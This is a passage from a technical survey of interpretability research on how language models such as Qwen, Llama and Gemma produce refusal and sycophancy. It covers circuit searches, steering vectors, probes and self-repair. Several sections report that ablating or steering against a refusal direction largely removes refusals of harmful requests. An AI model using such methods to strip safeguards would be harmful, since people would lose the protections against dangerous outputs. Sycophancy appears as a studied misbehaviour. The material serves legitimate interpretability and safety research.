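*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG also requires a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one token by token. A harmful request rarely has a harmless counterpart of the same length. Researchers who study directions can avoid this problem by running the same prompt twice and changing the activations in one run. The direction then defines what "corrupted" means, which makes the search easier to set up but limits what it can find.

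### What rebuilds the refusal coordinate

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the layer where they had measured a direction and applied EAP-IG to each side of the cut. Before the cut, they searched for a reconstruction circuit, a set of edges that rebuilds the coordinate, using the coordinate itself as $M$. After the cut, they searched for a transmission circuit, a set of edges that carries a change in the coordinate to the output, using a difference between token scores as $M$.

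Their refusal direction is the difference in means at layer 15 between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, selected the way Arditi and colleagues had. On 64 new harmful prompts, the average log-odds of refusal were 4.943, or odds of about 140 to 1. Removing the direction from layer 15 at every prompt token lowered the average log-odds to −4.064, and removing it from all layers lowered them to −12.642.

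For the reconstruction circuit, the clean run used an ordinary harmful prompt, and the corrupted run used the same prompt with the direction ablated at every layer. $M$ was the layer-15 coordinate summed over all prompt tokens. A graph of 699 edges, 0.27% of the 260,956 candidates, reached a faithfulness of 98.84% and an $N$ of 93.90%. Its edges all lie on complete paths from the start of the network to the coordinate.

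To see whether such edges affect refusal itself, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested a different, larger set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, without requiring complete paths. The model refused 93.8% of 64 prompts normally and 6.3% with the direction ablated everywhere. It refused 95.3% when only the 3,000 edges kept their clean values and 20.3% when only those edges were corrupted. Corrupting them lowered the log-odds at the end of the prompt from 4.943 to −9.734, whereas corrupting any of three random sets of the same size left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70.

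They then kept the 3,000 edges corrupt and put back a single number per prompt token, the clean coordinate at layer 15. The log-odds rose to 4.099, which recovers

$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} = 94.2\%$$

of the loss. Restoring the entire layer-15 state brought them back to 4.943. So nearly all the damage from corrupting these edges passed through one coordinate. This is less surprising than it sounds, since the search had chosen the edges for their effect on that coordinate. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu are careful to say that the result doesn't make natural refusal one-dimensional. It also concerns only the log-odds of the first reply token.

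The ablated baseline also limits the result. EAP-IG gives an edge a high score only if its output differs between the clean and corrupted runs, and here both runs use the same harmful request. A head that detects harm and writes its output orthogonal to the refusal direction may hardly change when that direction is ablated, so its edges would score close to zero. Leaving the head out of the circuit would not lower faithfulness either, because its corrupted output still contains the harm signal. The 699 edges could therefore be the ones that turn an existing harm signal into the refusal coordinate and pass that coordinate between layers, while the components that detect harm remain outside the circuit. Finding those components would require comparing harmful and harmless requests, which this experiment did not do.

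### Carrying the change to the output

To find a transmission circuit, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu lowered the refusal coordinate by steering at layer 15 on every prompt token and every generated token. They treated the steered run as the clean run and the unsteered run as the corrupted one. The two replies soon diverge, so comparing them position by position would be meaningless. They therefore fed the same reply text to both runs and kept only the positions where the runs would choose different next tokens. At these positions, $M$ is the score of the steered run's choice minus the score of the unsteered run's choice.

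A connected circuit of 8,000 edges, 4.12% of those after the cut, reached a faithfulness of 87.05% and an $N$ of 99.69%. The effect on full replies to 64 new prompts was clear:

| Where steering could act | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (no steering) | 98.44% |
| All edges | 3.13% |
| Only the circuit | 9.38% |
| Only a random circuit of the same size | 98.44% |
| All edges except the circuit | 98.44% |
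| All edges except a random circuit | 7.81% |

The circuit is necessary and nearly sufficient for the effect of steering, and it outperforms a random set of edges of the same size. Without steering, the model may still use other edges to turn a harmful request into a refusal. Steering also shifts the coordinate at every token and throughout the reply, which an ordinary harmless prompt may never do.

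Cutting the network at the direction helped in the search for a circuit from input to output, though the researchers tested this with only one corruption, the ablation at all layers, and one target, the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt. They joined the 699-edge reconstruction circuit to a new downstream circuit of 10,000 edges. The joined circuit had a faithfulness of 85.61%, against 71.10% for an equally large set of edges from a single search across the whole network. The single search needed 21,605 edges to reach a similar faithfulness with complete paths. With only the joined circuit working, the model refused 90.63% of prompts, close to its normal 98.44%. With only the equally large set from the single search, it refused 51.56%.

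The layer where the direction controls refusal is therefore a good place to divide the search. But the first half of the joined circuit passed its entire layer-15 state to the second half, not only the refusal coordinate, so the comparison doesn't show that refusal passes through a single number.

### Why sycophancy is harder to trace

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user too much. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu asked the model the same questions under paired instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and one for normal ones. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. They computed two directions, one at layer 15 from the last prompt token and one at layer 20 from the average over the reply's tokens.

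On 300 questions, steering away from sycophancy with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between the two instructions. The reply direction closed 21.0%, and both together closed 74.9%. The two interventions also differed in strength of effect, layer and timing, so these figures don't establish whether the directions act through separate mechanisms.

A circuit of 2,998 edges, 4.27% of the candidates, carried the reply direction's effect to the output, making it about as compact as the circuit for refusal. Full steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, steering through the circuit alone lowered it to 39.4, and steering through a random circuit left it at 79.7.

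Reconstructing the coordinates took a much broader circuit. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges rebuilt either coordinate almost perfectly, but many of them fed straight into the coordinate and had no complete path back to the input. Such edges mostly show which components write to the coordinate, much as an exact split does. When the researchers required complete paths, the prompt coordinate took 16,451 edges to pass the 85% threshold. The reply coordinate reached only 77.1% with 14,656 edges, the largest circuit they tried for it.

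The gap between 699 edges for refusal and 16,451 for sycophancy isn't enough to conclude that only refusal has a compact source, because the corrupted runs were different. The researchers ablated the refusal direction at every layer, but for sycophancy they replaced the coordinate with its value under the normal instruction, and only at the relevant tokens. This choice of corruption could account for some of the gap. They also warn that edge counts aren't directly comparable when targets and boundaries differ.

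The results were very different when they used a more natural corruption for sycophancy, in which the corrupted run received the normal instruction. Corrupting 50 high-scoring edges lowered the sycophancy score from 80.19 to 45.87, while corrupting 50 random edges lowered it only to 72.02. But the 50 high-scoring edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the reply coordinate. A complete circuit from the instruction to the coordinate needed 200,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 82.89%. Tracing the behaviour from instruction to output, without going through any direction, took 99,979 edges to reach 76.8%. A smaller circuit of 9,776 edges was necessary, since corrupting it removed the sycophancy, but keeping only that circuit lowered the score from its normal 81.95 to 27.38.

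A broad circuit is what we would expect if the behaviour depends on much more than one coordinate. To measure how much, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu took the layer-20 state $x^{+}$ under the sycophantic instruction and gave it the coordinate of the paired state $x^{-}$ under the normal one:

$$x' = x^{+} + \left(v\cdot x^{-} - v\cdot x^{+}\right)v$$

In a separate experiment, they kept the coordinate and replaced everything orthogonal to it. They measured how strongly the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one. Replacing the coordinate removed 29.73% of the shift in preference that the instruction caused. Replacing the rest of the state removed 48.51%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.80%. The remaining fifth probably comes from the prompt tokens, which the researchers left unchanged and later layers can still read.

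A share of 30% is a lot for one dimension out of thousands, so the model appears to use the direction. But most of the instruction's effect does not pass through it, even though steering along the direction reliably changes the answers. This test is also better evidence about natural behaviour than the one that gave 94.2% for refusal, because both of its runs use ordinary instructions. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and swapping the refusal coordinate between harmful and harmless prompts in the same way might well have given a share below 94.2%.

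### How steering passes through attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied in more detail how the refusal direction takes effect. They steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B towards refusal on harmless prompts and away from it on harmful ones.

They too compared a steered with an unsteered run over a whole reply. The two runs differ only by the vector $\alpha v$ that steering adds at the chosen layer, so the blends of the two runs that EAP-IG uses are runs with weaker steering. With ten steps, the method averages gradients from runs at roughly a tenth, two tenths and so on up to the full strength. They scored each edge at every reply position where the two runs predicted different tokens, then averaged the scores over positions and prompts. They did this for replies from both the steered and the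 unsteered model to avoid favouring one kind of text.

Recovering 85% of the steering effect took about 10% of the edges at or after the steering layer in Gemma (900 of 8,790), 11% in Llama (13,500 of 124,441) and 8% in Qwen (16,100 of 195,865). The edges left out of a circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves, and random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The circuits that Cheng and colleagues call highly localised contain a small share of the edges, but even a tenth of the edges can involve nearly all the components. From the steering layer onwards, Gemma has 88 heads and 11 MLPs, so 900 edges are enough to connect each of them several times over. The result therefore leaves open whether a few heads could produce the effect.

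They repeated the search with two other steering vectors, trained by gradient descent instead of taken as a difference in means. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% of their edges, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. The simplest explanation is that the later layers have a common route from many refusal-related directions to the output. Some of the overlap may not be specific to refusal, since Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits share many components even when the tasks are unrelated.

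#### Values matter more than attention patterns

A steering vector can change where a head attends, through the queries and keys, or what it copies, through the values. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice for each new token, first without steering and then with it. In the steered run they replaced every head's attention pattern with the one from the unsteered run. Then they did the same with the values instead of the patterns.

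Freezing the attention patterns reduced steering success by an average of 8.83 percentage points across the three models and both kinds of prompt, while freezing the values reduced it by 64.00 points. Freezing the patterns had a larger effect in Llama, where steering success fell by 11 points on harmless prompts and 15 on harmful ones. Few of the highest-scoring edges led to queries or keys, and none of Gemma's top 100 did, which fits the smaller effect of freezing the patterns than the values. About half of the top edges in each model led to MLPs, which the researchers did not examine closely.

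Algebra explains much of the result. Before a head reads the stream, the model divides the vector at each token $j$ by its size $s_j$ and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. If steering has added $\alpha v$, the head reads

$$\hat{x}_j = \frac{\gamma \odot x_j}{s_j} + \frac{\alpha\,(\gamma \odot v)}{s_j}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and $s_j$ is the size of the steered vector. Putting this into the formula for a head's output gives

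$$a_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{s_j}\, W_O W_V (\gamma \odot x_j) \;+\; \alpha\left(\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{s_j}\right) W_O W_V (\gamma \odot v)$$

Cheng and colleagues call the last vector, $W_O W_V(\gamma \odot v)$, the head's steering value vector. It depends only on the head's weights and the steering vector, so it is the same for every prompt. The prompt affects only the positive number in front of it. (Gemma 2 also normalises what its attention layers write, which adds a second set of gains.)

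The number in front hardly depends on where the head attends, because steering adds the same vector at every token and the attention weights sum to one. If the stream had the same size $s$ at every token, the number would be $\alpha / s$ whatever the pattern. Suppose $\alpha = 2$ and the sizes at two tokens are 10 and 5. Attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give $2 \times (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.24$, and the reverse gives $2 \times (0.02 + 0.16) = 0.36$. If both sizes were 10, the result would be 0.2 in each case. Attention patterns could matter much more for an intervention at only a few tokens, and for the model's normal refusals, in which some tokens contain evidence of harm and others don't.

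In the freezing experiment, steering could also affect the patterns indirectly, because each unsteered run processed a reply that steering had already shaped. The 8.83 points therefore measure only what is lost when steering can't change the patterns within a single step.

To test the steering value vectors directly, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the steering vector from the input to each head's value matrix. This caused a loss of 47.00 points, nearly three quarters of the loss from freezing the values. Subtracting the vector from the MLPs' inputs caused a loss of 45.17 points. The two losses overlap, so they can't be added together. They show that much of the steering effect begins with heads and MLPs reading the added vector directly from the stream, without needing any earlier component to process it.

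Cheng and colleagues also compared the steering value vectors with the model's unembedding vectors to find which words each one promotes, which can indicate what a head contributes. In Gemma, one head in layer 16 promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding" under all three steering methods. Another, in layer 17, worked against the steering, and words connected with harm appeared only when the researchers reversed the sign of its vector. In Llama, the steering value vectors of several heads promoted recognisable words about refusal, although the difference-in-means vector itself did not. The researchers chose the words they show by hand from each head's top 20, so the examples illustrate the method but are weaker evidence of what a head does.

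### Features behind a concept and behind the next token

Refusal and sycophancy are behaviours, but a model can also represent a concept without acting on it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes an insult. A model might recognise the insult as toxic and then continue the report with a harmless word such as "removed". Explaining why it chose "removed" would not show how it recognised the insult.

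Their method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, instead traces the sources of a concept's coordinate. They trained linear probes (classifiers that detect a concept from the activations) for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Each probe's direction was a difference in means, so its score is the coordinate $v \cdot x$ from earlier sections. They computed this score at the last token of the prompt, at the layer where the average score on examples of the concept rose most steeply.

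This method uses features, which are finer units than heads and MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's MLPs and reproduces their outputs with a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. A feature can also help reproduce the outputs of MLPs in later layers, so one feature can represent a signal that persists through the network. Palit and colleagues fixed the attention patterns, normalisation scales and other nonlinear parts at their values on the prompt. This made the remaining computation linear, so they could trace each feature's influence on the target and keep the features that together accounted for 80% of the total.

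For each prompt, the researchers built one graph ending at the concept's score and another ending at the next token's score. They then removed the features that appeared only in the concept graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table gives the resulting concept score for Gemma-2-2B, then the share of prompts on which the next token changed.

| Concept | Normal score | Concept-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
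|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) | 36.50 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 (0%) | 28.70 (100%) | 0.57 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 (0%) | −20.91 (92%) | −11.24 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) | 2.93 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation of a concept and its choice of the next token rely on separable circuits. For toxicity and sentiment, removing the concept-only features greatly lowered the score and never changed the next token. The separation is still partial, because removing the shared features also lowered both scores. Removing about 166 shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 points, slightly more than removing about 190 concept-only features did. The sentiment score fell by 28 points when the shared features were removed and by 40 when the concept-only features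 were. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for most of the score. The experiment also selected features for influencing one target and not the other, so it was likely to find some separation. It is useful because it confirmed with real ablations what the frozen, linear attribution had predicted.

The same test on Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results for toxicity but little evidence about truthfulness. The truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time at the chosen layer, barely better than guessing, and only about 11 features were specific to it.

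Some concepts have more localised sources than others. Two features in the first layer carried much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about a person's mental capacity, the other to expletives and slurs, and each appeared in about half of the prompts. Sentiment had no source this clear. Its most informative feature was equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it apparently detected that the text was a review, not whether the reviewer liked the film.

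A direction can contain features that are not specific to the behaviour it is meant to represent. Many of the false statements in the truthfulness data put a city in the wrong country, and tracing the truthfulness direction back to its sources showed that one of the most informative features responded strongly to place names of all kinds. Ablating that feature could lower the "truth" score without affecting how the model judges statements on other topics.

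## Why a few heads can fail to account for a steering effect

Before they found one direction that controls refusal, Arditi and Obeso looked for refusal in individual attention heads. Their December 2023 post *Refusal mechanisms* identifies six heads in Llama-2-7b-chat that could make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the same six heads didn't stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

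They worked with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all of the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object such as a bomb or a pie. They measured refusal as the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" at the last token of the prompt. When they patched activations from harmful runs into harmless ones, they unexpectedly found a refusal signal at the token just after the request, where the chat format starts to close the user's turn. Copying the stream at that token in layer 9 from a harmful run made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. The refusal still mentioned pies, so the patch had not simply changed the object from a pie to a bomb.

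Most of this signal came from heads in layers 5 to 10, and six of the model's 1,024 heads passed the researchers' cut-off. When the researchers copied only these six heads' outputs into a harmless run, the model offered to help with the pie, then said it could not give a recipe with harmful or illegal ingredients. When they doubled the six outputs, the model refused outright.

Arditi and Obeso tested whether suppressing six attention heads would stop the model from refusing harmful requests. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt and, separately, ablated the heads. The model still refused strongly both times, and they concluded that other pathways also trigger refusal.

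For each of the six heads, the researchers took the average difference between its outputs on harmful and harmless prompts. These vectors were similar, so the researchers averaged them into one and added it to the stream at the same token in layers 5 to 10. The model then refused to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting the vector stopped it from refusing a harmful request, although removing the six heads had not switched refusal off.

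### Three units against a threshold of six

The earlier example of a 10-unit gap can produce the same pattern. Three heads together write 3 units of the coordinate, forty more write 2, the MLPs write 6 and two other heads write −1. Suppose the coordinate is 0 on a harmless prompt and the model refuses whenever the coordinate reaches 6.

| Prompt | Intervention | Coordinate | Does the model refuse? |
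|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | 0 | No |
| Harmless | Patch in the top three heads | 3 | No |
| Harmless | Patch in the top three heads, doubled | 6 | Yes |
| Harmless | Add the whole difference-in-means vector | 10 | Yes |
| Harmful | None | 10 | Yes |
| Harmful | Remove the top three heads | 7 | Yes |
| Harmful | Ablate the direction | 0 | No |

Any threshold above 3 and up to 6 gives the same answers. In general, let $T$ be the whole gap, $s$ the part that a chosen set of heads writes, and $\theta$ the threshold. The set is enough to trigger the behaviour if $s \ge \theta$. It is needed for the behaviour if removing it takes the coordinate below the threshold, which means $T - s < \theta$. Putting the two conditions together gives

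$$s \ge \theta > T - s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > \tfrac{T}{2}$$

So wherever the threshold lies, a set must write more than half of the gap to be both sufficient and necessary. The ten strongest heads in OLMo-3 write less than half, even when the MLPs are left out of the total, so they can't be both if refusal in that model depends on the coordinate in this simple way.

Real refusals are less abrupt than the table suggests, as the half-hearted reply about the pie shows. Arditi and Obeso also didn't measure how much of the coordinate their six heads supplied, so the threshold explanation of their result is plausible but unconfirmed. Subtracting the averaged vector stopped refusal, but replacing the heads' outputs with harmless ones did not. This fits the threshold explanation badly if they subtracted the vector once in each of the six layers, at its original length, because they would then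 have removed about what the six heads write together, and the replacement should remove about as much.

The arithmetic also doesn't show why the set of heads falls short. Other components may write the rest of the coordinate, the heads may work only in combination, other components may compensate when a head is removed, steering may push the activation further along the direction than the model ever does, or the behaviour may depend on many components that read the direction. An experiment that only counts refusals can fail to distinguish these explanations.

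### The rest comes from MLPs and many small writers

In the 10-unit example, the MLPs write more than the heads do. All 43 heads that write towards refusal supply only 5 units between them, so no set of heads could reach the threshold of 6 at normal strength.

Siu and colleagues looked for a small set of attention layers and MLPs in each of four chat models where removing the refusal direction from their outputs, before those outputs joined the residual stream, worked as well as ablating it in the whole stream. They couldn't try every subset, so they started with all the components before the chosen layer and repeatedly dropped the one that mattered least. At first they judged this by the coordinate along the refusal direction on harmful prompts, keeping at least 95% of the full reduction. They then judged it by behaviour, and stopped when dropping any further component would have weakened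 the effect by more than five percentage points.

The resulting sets keep 88 to 101% of the effect of ablating the direction in the stream at that layer. The table's last column gives the effect of editing only the components outside the set.

| Model | Attention layers in the set | MLPs in the set | Share of all components | Effect kept | Effect of editing only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
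| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |

MLPs outnumber attention layers in every set, so a search restricted to heads would have missed most of the members. On harmless prompts, these MLPs mostly keep writing towards refusal, unlike several of the attention layers. The MLPs seem to supply a constant push that attention adjusts to suit the request. A search for components whose output changes between harmful and harmless prompts would therefore favour attention, even where MLPs supply much of the coordinate.

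The difference between the last two columns could come from a threshold rather than a compact mechanism. The selected sets write 50 to 63% of the gap, so editing them leaves 37 to 50% of it, while editing everything else leaves 50 to 63%. If refusal needs about half of the gap, editing the selected set stops refusal and editing the rest doesn't, even though the two groups write similar amounts. This comparison is rough because editing an early component also changes what later ones write. The partial effects in Qwen and Mistral suggest that refusal in those models doesn't depend on the selected set alone.

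The search also shows that testing components one at a time can mislead. At the start, when nearly all the components were being edited, leaving out any one of them made almost no difference in any of the four models. Agarwal and colleagues found similar redundancy in Phi-4. Individual components mattered only after Siu and colleagues had pruned the others. In 55 to 73% of the pruning steps, candidates were nearly tied. When they broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared in every version of a model's set, and another 3 to 9 varied between versions with little change in the result.

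Some of what the many components with small contributions add along the direction may be unrelated to refusal. Removing the direction from every earlier component lowered Phi-4-mini's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22 percentage points, while the smaller edit lowered it by 2. The smaller edit also left out about half of the direction's entries, so the comparison doesn't show which components caused the drop.

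If a few heads fail only because the patched set leaves out other components that write to the direction, any two sets that supply the same total along it should have the same effect on the behaviour. A researcher can test this by patching in larger and larger sets, MLPs included, and recording both the coordinate along the direction and the behaviour. Steering at partial strength gives the threshold for comparison, which is the coordinate at which the behaviour appears.

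### Heads that work only in combination

Researchers usually rank heads by testing them one at a time, which can give a misleading ranking if the heads depend on one another. The table shows what happens with two heads that together produce a behaviour of strength 1. The first two columns of numbers give the strength after patching heads into a run without the behaviour, and the last two give the drop in strength after removing heads from a run that has it.

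| How the heads combine | One patched in | Both patched in | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The behaviour needs both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a behaviour needs two heads together, patching in either one alone does nothing, so a ranking based on single patches would discard both. A ranking based on single removals would also discard both if either head is enough, because the remaining head still produces the behaviour.

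*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives a measured example, using English words that Llama-2-7B can receive as either one token or two. The model rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter measured success by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the activations for the split word and for the same word as one token. They then copied activations from a successful run into a failed run with the same last token, and measured how far the patched run moved towards the successful word.

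Copying the whole attention output of layer 1 at the last piece closed 53% of the gap. One head alone closed 17%, and two others closed 7% when patched together. Patching all three closed 39%, which is 15 percentage points more than the sum of those two effects. The other heads in the layer accounted for the remaining 14 points or so, each contributing a little.

Heads in the same layer read the same input, so none of these three can respond to what another one wrote. Their combined output is exactly the sum of their separate outputs, so the extra 15 points must arise later in the network. Busigin and Pinter give good evidence that they arise in the MLP of the same layer, which combines the signal from the heads with the embedding of the last piece. Zeroing the MLP's output lowered the similarity in successful runs from 0.95 to 0.78. The three heads' own outputs hardly pointed towards the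 finished word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to its embedding, so an exact split along that direction would have attributed little to them. The study concerns word meaning, not a behaviour controlled by steering, but heads and MLPs could combine in the same way in a circuit for refusal.

The evidence for cooperating heads in a steered behaviour is weaker. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's accuracy on mathematics problems without changing its weights. They studied the vector for the second-to-last layer closely because only one more layer processes it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the vector after that layer's attention kept about 70% of the gain in accuracy, so attention seemed to supply the other 30%. They then steered the input of one head at a time, and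 the inputs of all heads but one. No single head closed the remaining gap, which they took as a sign that several heads cooperate.

Sinii and colleagues also trained a new vector directly at the point after attention, and it worked as well as the original. The gain therefore doesn't require attention. They leave open whether several heads cooperate or the original vector largely bypasses them.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steering only the input to one head's value matrix did give the full gain. But, as with the heads that Cheng and colleagues studied, steering made this head write the same extra vector wherever it attended. Adding that vector directly after attention gives the same result, and a vector trained at that point again matched the original. The head converts the steering vector into a form that the MLP can use, but that doesn't mean it is the head that normally produces good reasoning.

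To test whether heads cooperate or too few of them write to the direction, a researcher can replace one head's contribution with an equal push along the direction. If the heads matter only through the activation's coordinate along the direction, the push will work as well as the head. If the behaviour still fails, the missing head supplies something that the direction doesn't capture. The researcher can also measure the coordinate after patching each head alone and then all of them together. If the joint change is larger than the sum of the separate changes, some heads affect the output of others. If the changes in the coordinate add up but the changes in behaviour don't, the interaction lies in the later components that read the direction.

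### Self-repair after a removal

So far, we have assumed that removing a head removes only what it wrote. In real models, later components often change their output in response and make up part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. It also describes late MLP layers that lower the score of the model's most likely token. The models were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might encourage backups, so dropout caused neither effect.

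Rushing and Nanda examined the effect further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives their measure as

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{DE}_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the output score after the ablation and $\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 2 units directly and the score falls by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5 units. An ablation would then suggest that the head matters a quarter as much as its direct effect implies.

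#### Backups in a known circuit

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case from GPT-2 Small, using the task with two names, where the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. The right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's, and ablating the three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads, already identified in earlier research, take over. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, much as in the table's row where either head is enough.

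Methods that study only the intact model tend to miss such backups. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much each head's importance grows when the primary heads are gone. Let $z_M$ be the model's output scores with the set $M$ ablated, and let $\mathcal{E}$ measure the size of a change in those scores. For primary heads $S$ and a candidate $u$, the growth is

$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}})$$

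A head scores about zero if ablating it does little in either case, or if it matters equally in both. A backup scores highly. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 58% for EAP-IG, the usual tool for circuit searches. Guessing would give 50%. The ranking no longer found the backups when other sets of three heads were removed, even though removing them did similar damage. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

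After removing the primary heads, they also held the outputs of the heads their method had selected at their normal values. The margin then fell sharply, which confirms that the change in those heads' outputs had been preserving the answer.

#### Opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of self-repair comes from later components that always oppose the signal, rather than from "backup" components that act only when something fails. Removing the signal also removes this opposition.

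They tested this on four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied these neurons' signal in steps instead of just deleting it. They called the strength of the signal $\lambda$, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no difference between true and false, and −1 for the value belonging to the opposite statement. For a later component $r$, they measured its contribution to the verdict at each strength and fitted

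$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons. A component that switches on only after a failure would stay flat and then jump. Most of the contributions instead followed a straight line between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, and lines fitted to three strengths predicted the results at others reasonably well. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. For 52 of them the slope was negative, so they pushed against the main neurons and pushed less as the signal weakened. A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B went from lowering the margin for the right verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9.

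Ahmad and colleagues chose these components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so 52 out of 81 isn't an estimate of how common such counterweights are in general. They found the same kind of opposition in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line.

Both kinds of self-repair can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from a small Pythia model one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly with each removal, while the heads that normally suppress copied words weakened until they had almost no suppressing effect by the tenth.

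In the 10-unit example, suppose that the two heads writing −0.5 each do so only in response to the top three heads. Removing the top three then lowers the coordinate to 8, not 7, because the other two heads stop writing their −0.5. If the refusal threshold is 7.5, plain addition wrongly predicts that the model stops refusing.

A researcher can detect self-repair by splitting the coordinate again after removing the heads. If the other components write exactly what they wrote before, there is no self-repair, and the coordinate falls by the removed heads' contribution. If some of them now write more, or oppose less, the new split shows which ones. Removing them along with the original heads should then do more damage than expected from removing each group separately. Arditi and Obeso didn't make this measurement, so we don't know whether self-repair helped Llama-2 to keep refusing.

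### Steering further than the writers can

Steering can also succeed where a set of components fails because it does something the model's own components never do. In that case, the failure is weak evidence about which components are important.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, studied how bilingual models choose the language of their replies. They built a direction from the output weights of Qwen3-4B by subtracting the average unembedding vector of five common English words from that of five common Chinese characters. They ranked the model's MLP neurons by how strongly each one responded to a change of language and how strongly it wrote along the direction. Ablating as many as 200 of the top neurons didn't produce any Chinese in reply to English prompts. In a smaller Qwen model, the ablation had no effect in either language direction.

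Adding the direction to the residual stream at layer 20 during generation, at a strength of 50, switched the reply to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 English prompts. No replies switched at strengths below about 30, and nearly all did above 40. So if the model's own components write along this direction in small amounts, patching in a few of them would not visibly change the reply, even if each one pushed toward Chinese.

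The effect also depended on the layer. At the same strength, steering in the first few layers produced garbled text, and steering from layer 24 onwards did nothing. An added vector stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, so the difference must come from how later components respond. Although Liu and colleagues built the direction from output weights, steering works here by changing the middle layers' output, and not just by raising the scores of Chinese characters.

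The neuron ablations don't rule out a small circuit for language choice, because Liu and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons and think that attention carries this choice. The neurons they found react to the language but write little along the direction. Their result shows that a list of the most responsive components can be useless for controlling a behaviour. Steering switched the language in only 3 of the 19 models they tested, and it failed for mathematics, code and factual recall in every model where they tried it.

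A steering vector can work without any head or MLP writing it. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as well as one for the second-to-last. No head or MLP comes after the last layer to read the last-layer vector, yet it closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To", and adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the same gain. Looking for the heads that write this vector would therefore be a mistake.

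To test for this cause, a researcher can measure the coordinate in runs that show the behaviour, copy only that value into runs that don't, and check whether the behaviour switches. All the components that write to the direction together supply only the natural gap between these runs, so if the behaviour needs a larger change to switch, no set of them can reproduce the steering effect. In the 10-unit example, a behaviour that appears only at a coordinate of 15 would respond to steering with 20 units but never to patching, even if the researcher patched all of these components up to that layer. Liu and colleagues report the steering strength for language choice but not the natural coordinate, so we can't tell whether a strength of 30 lies within the range the model uses.

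### Readers spread over many layers

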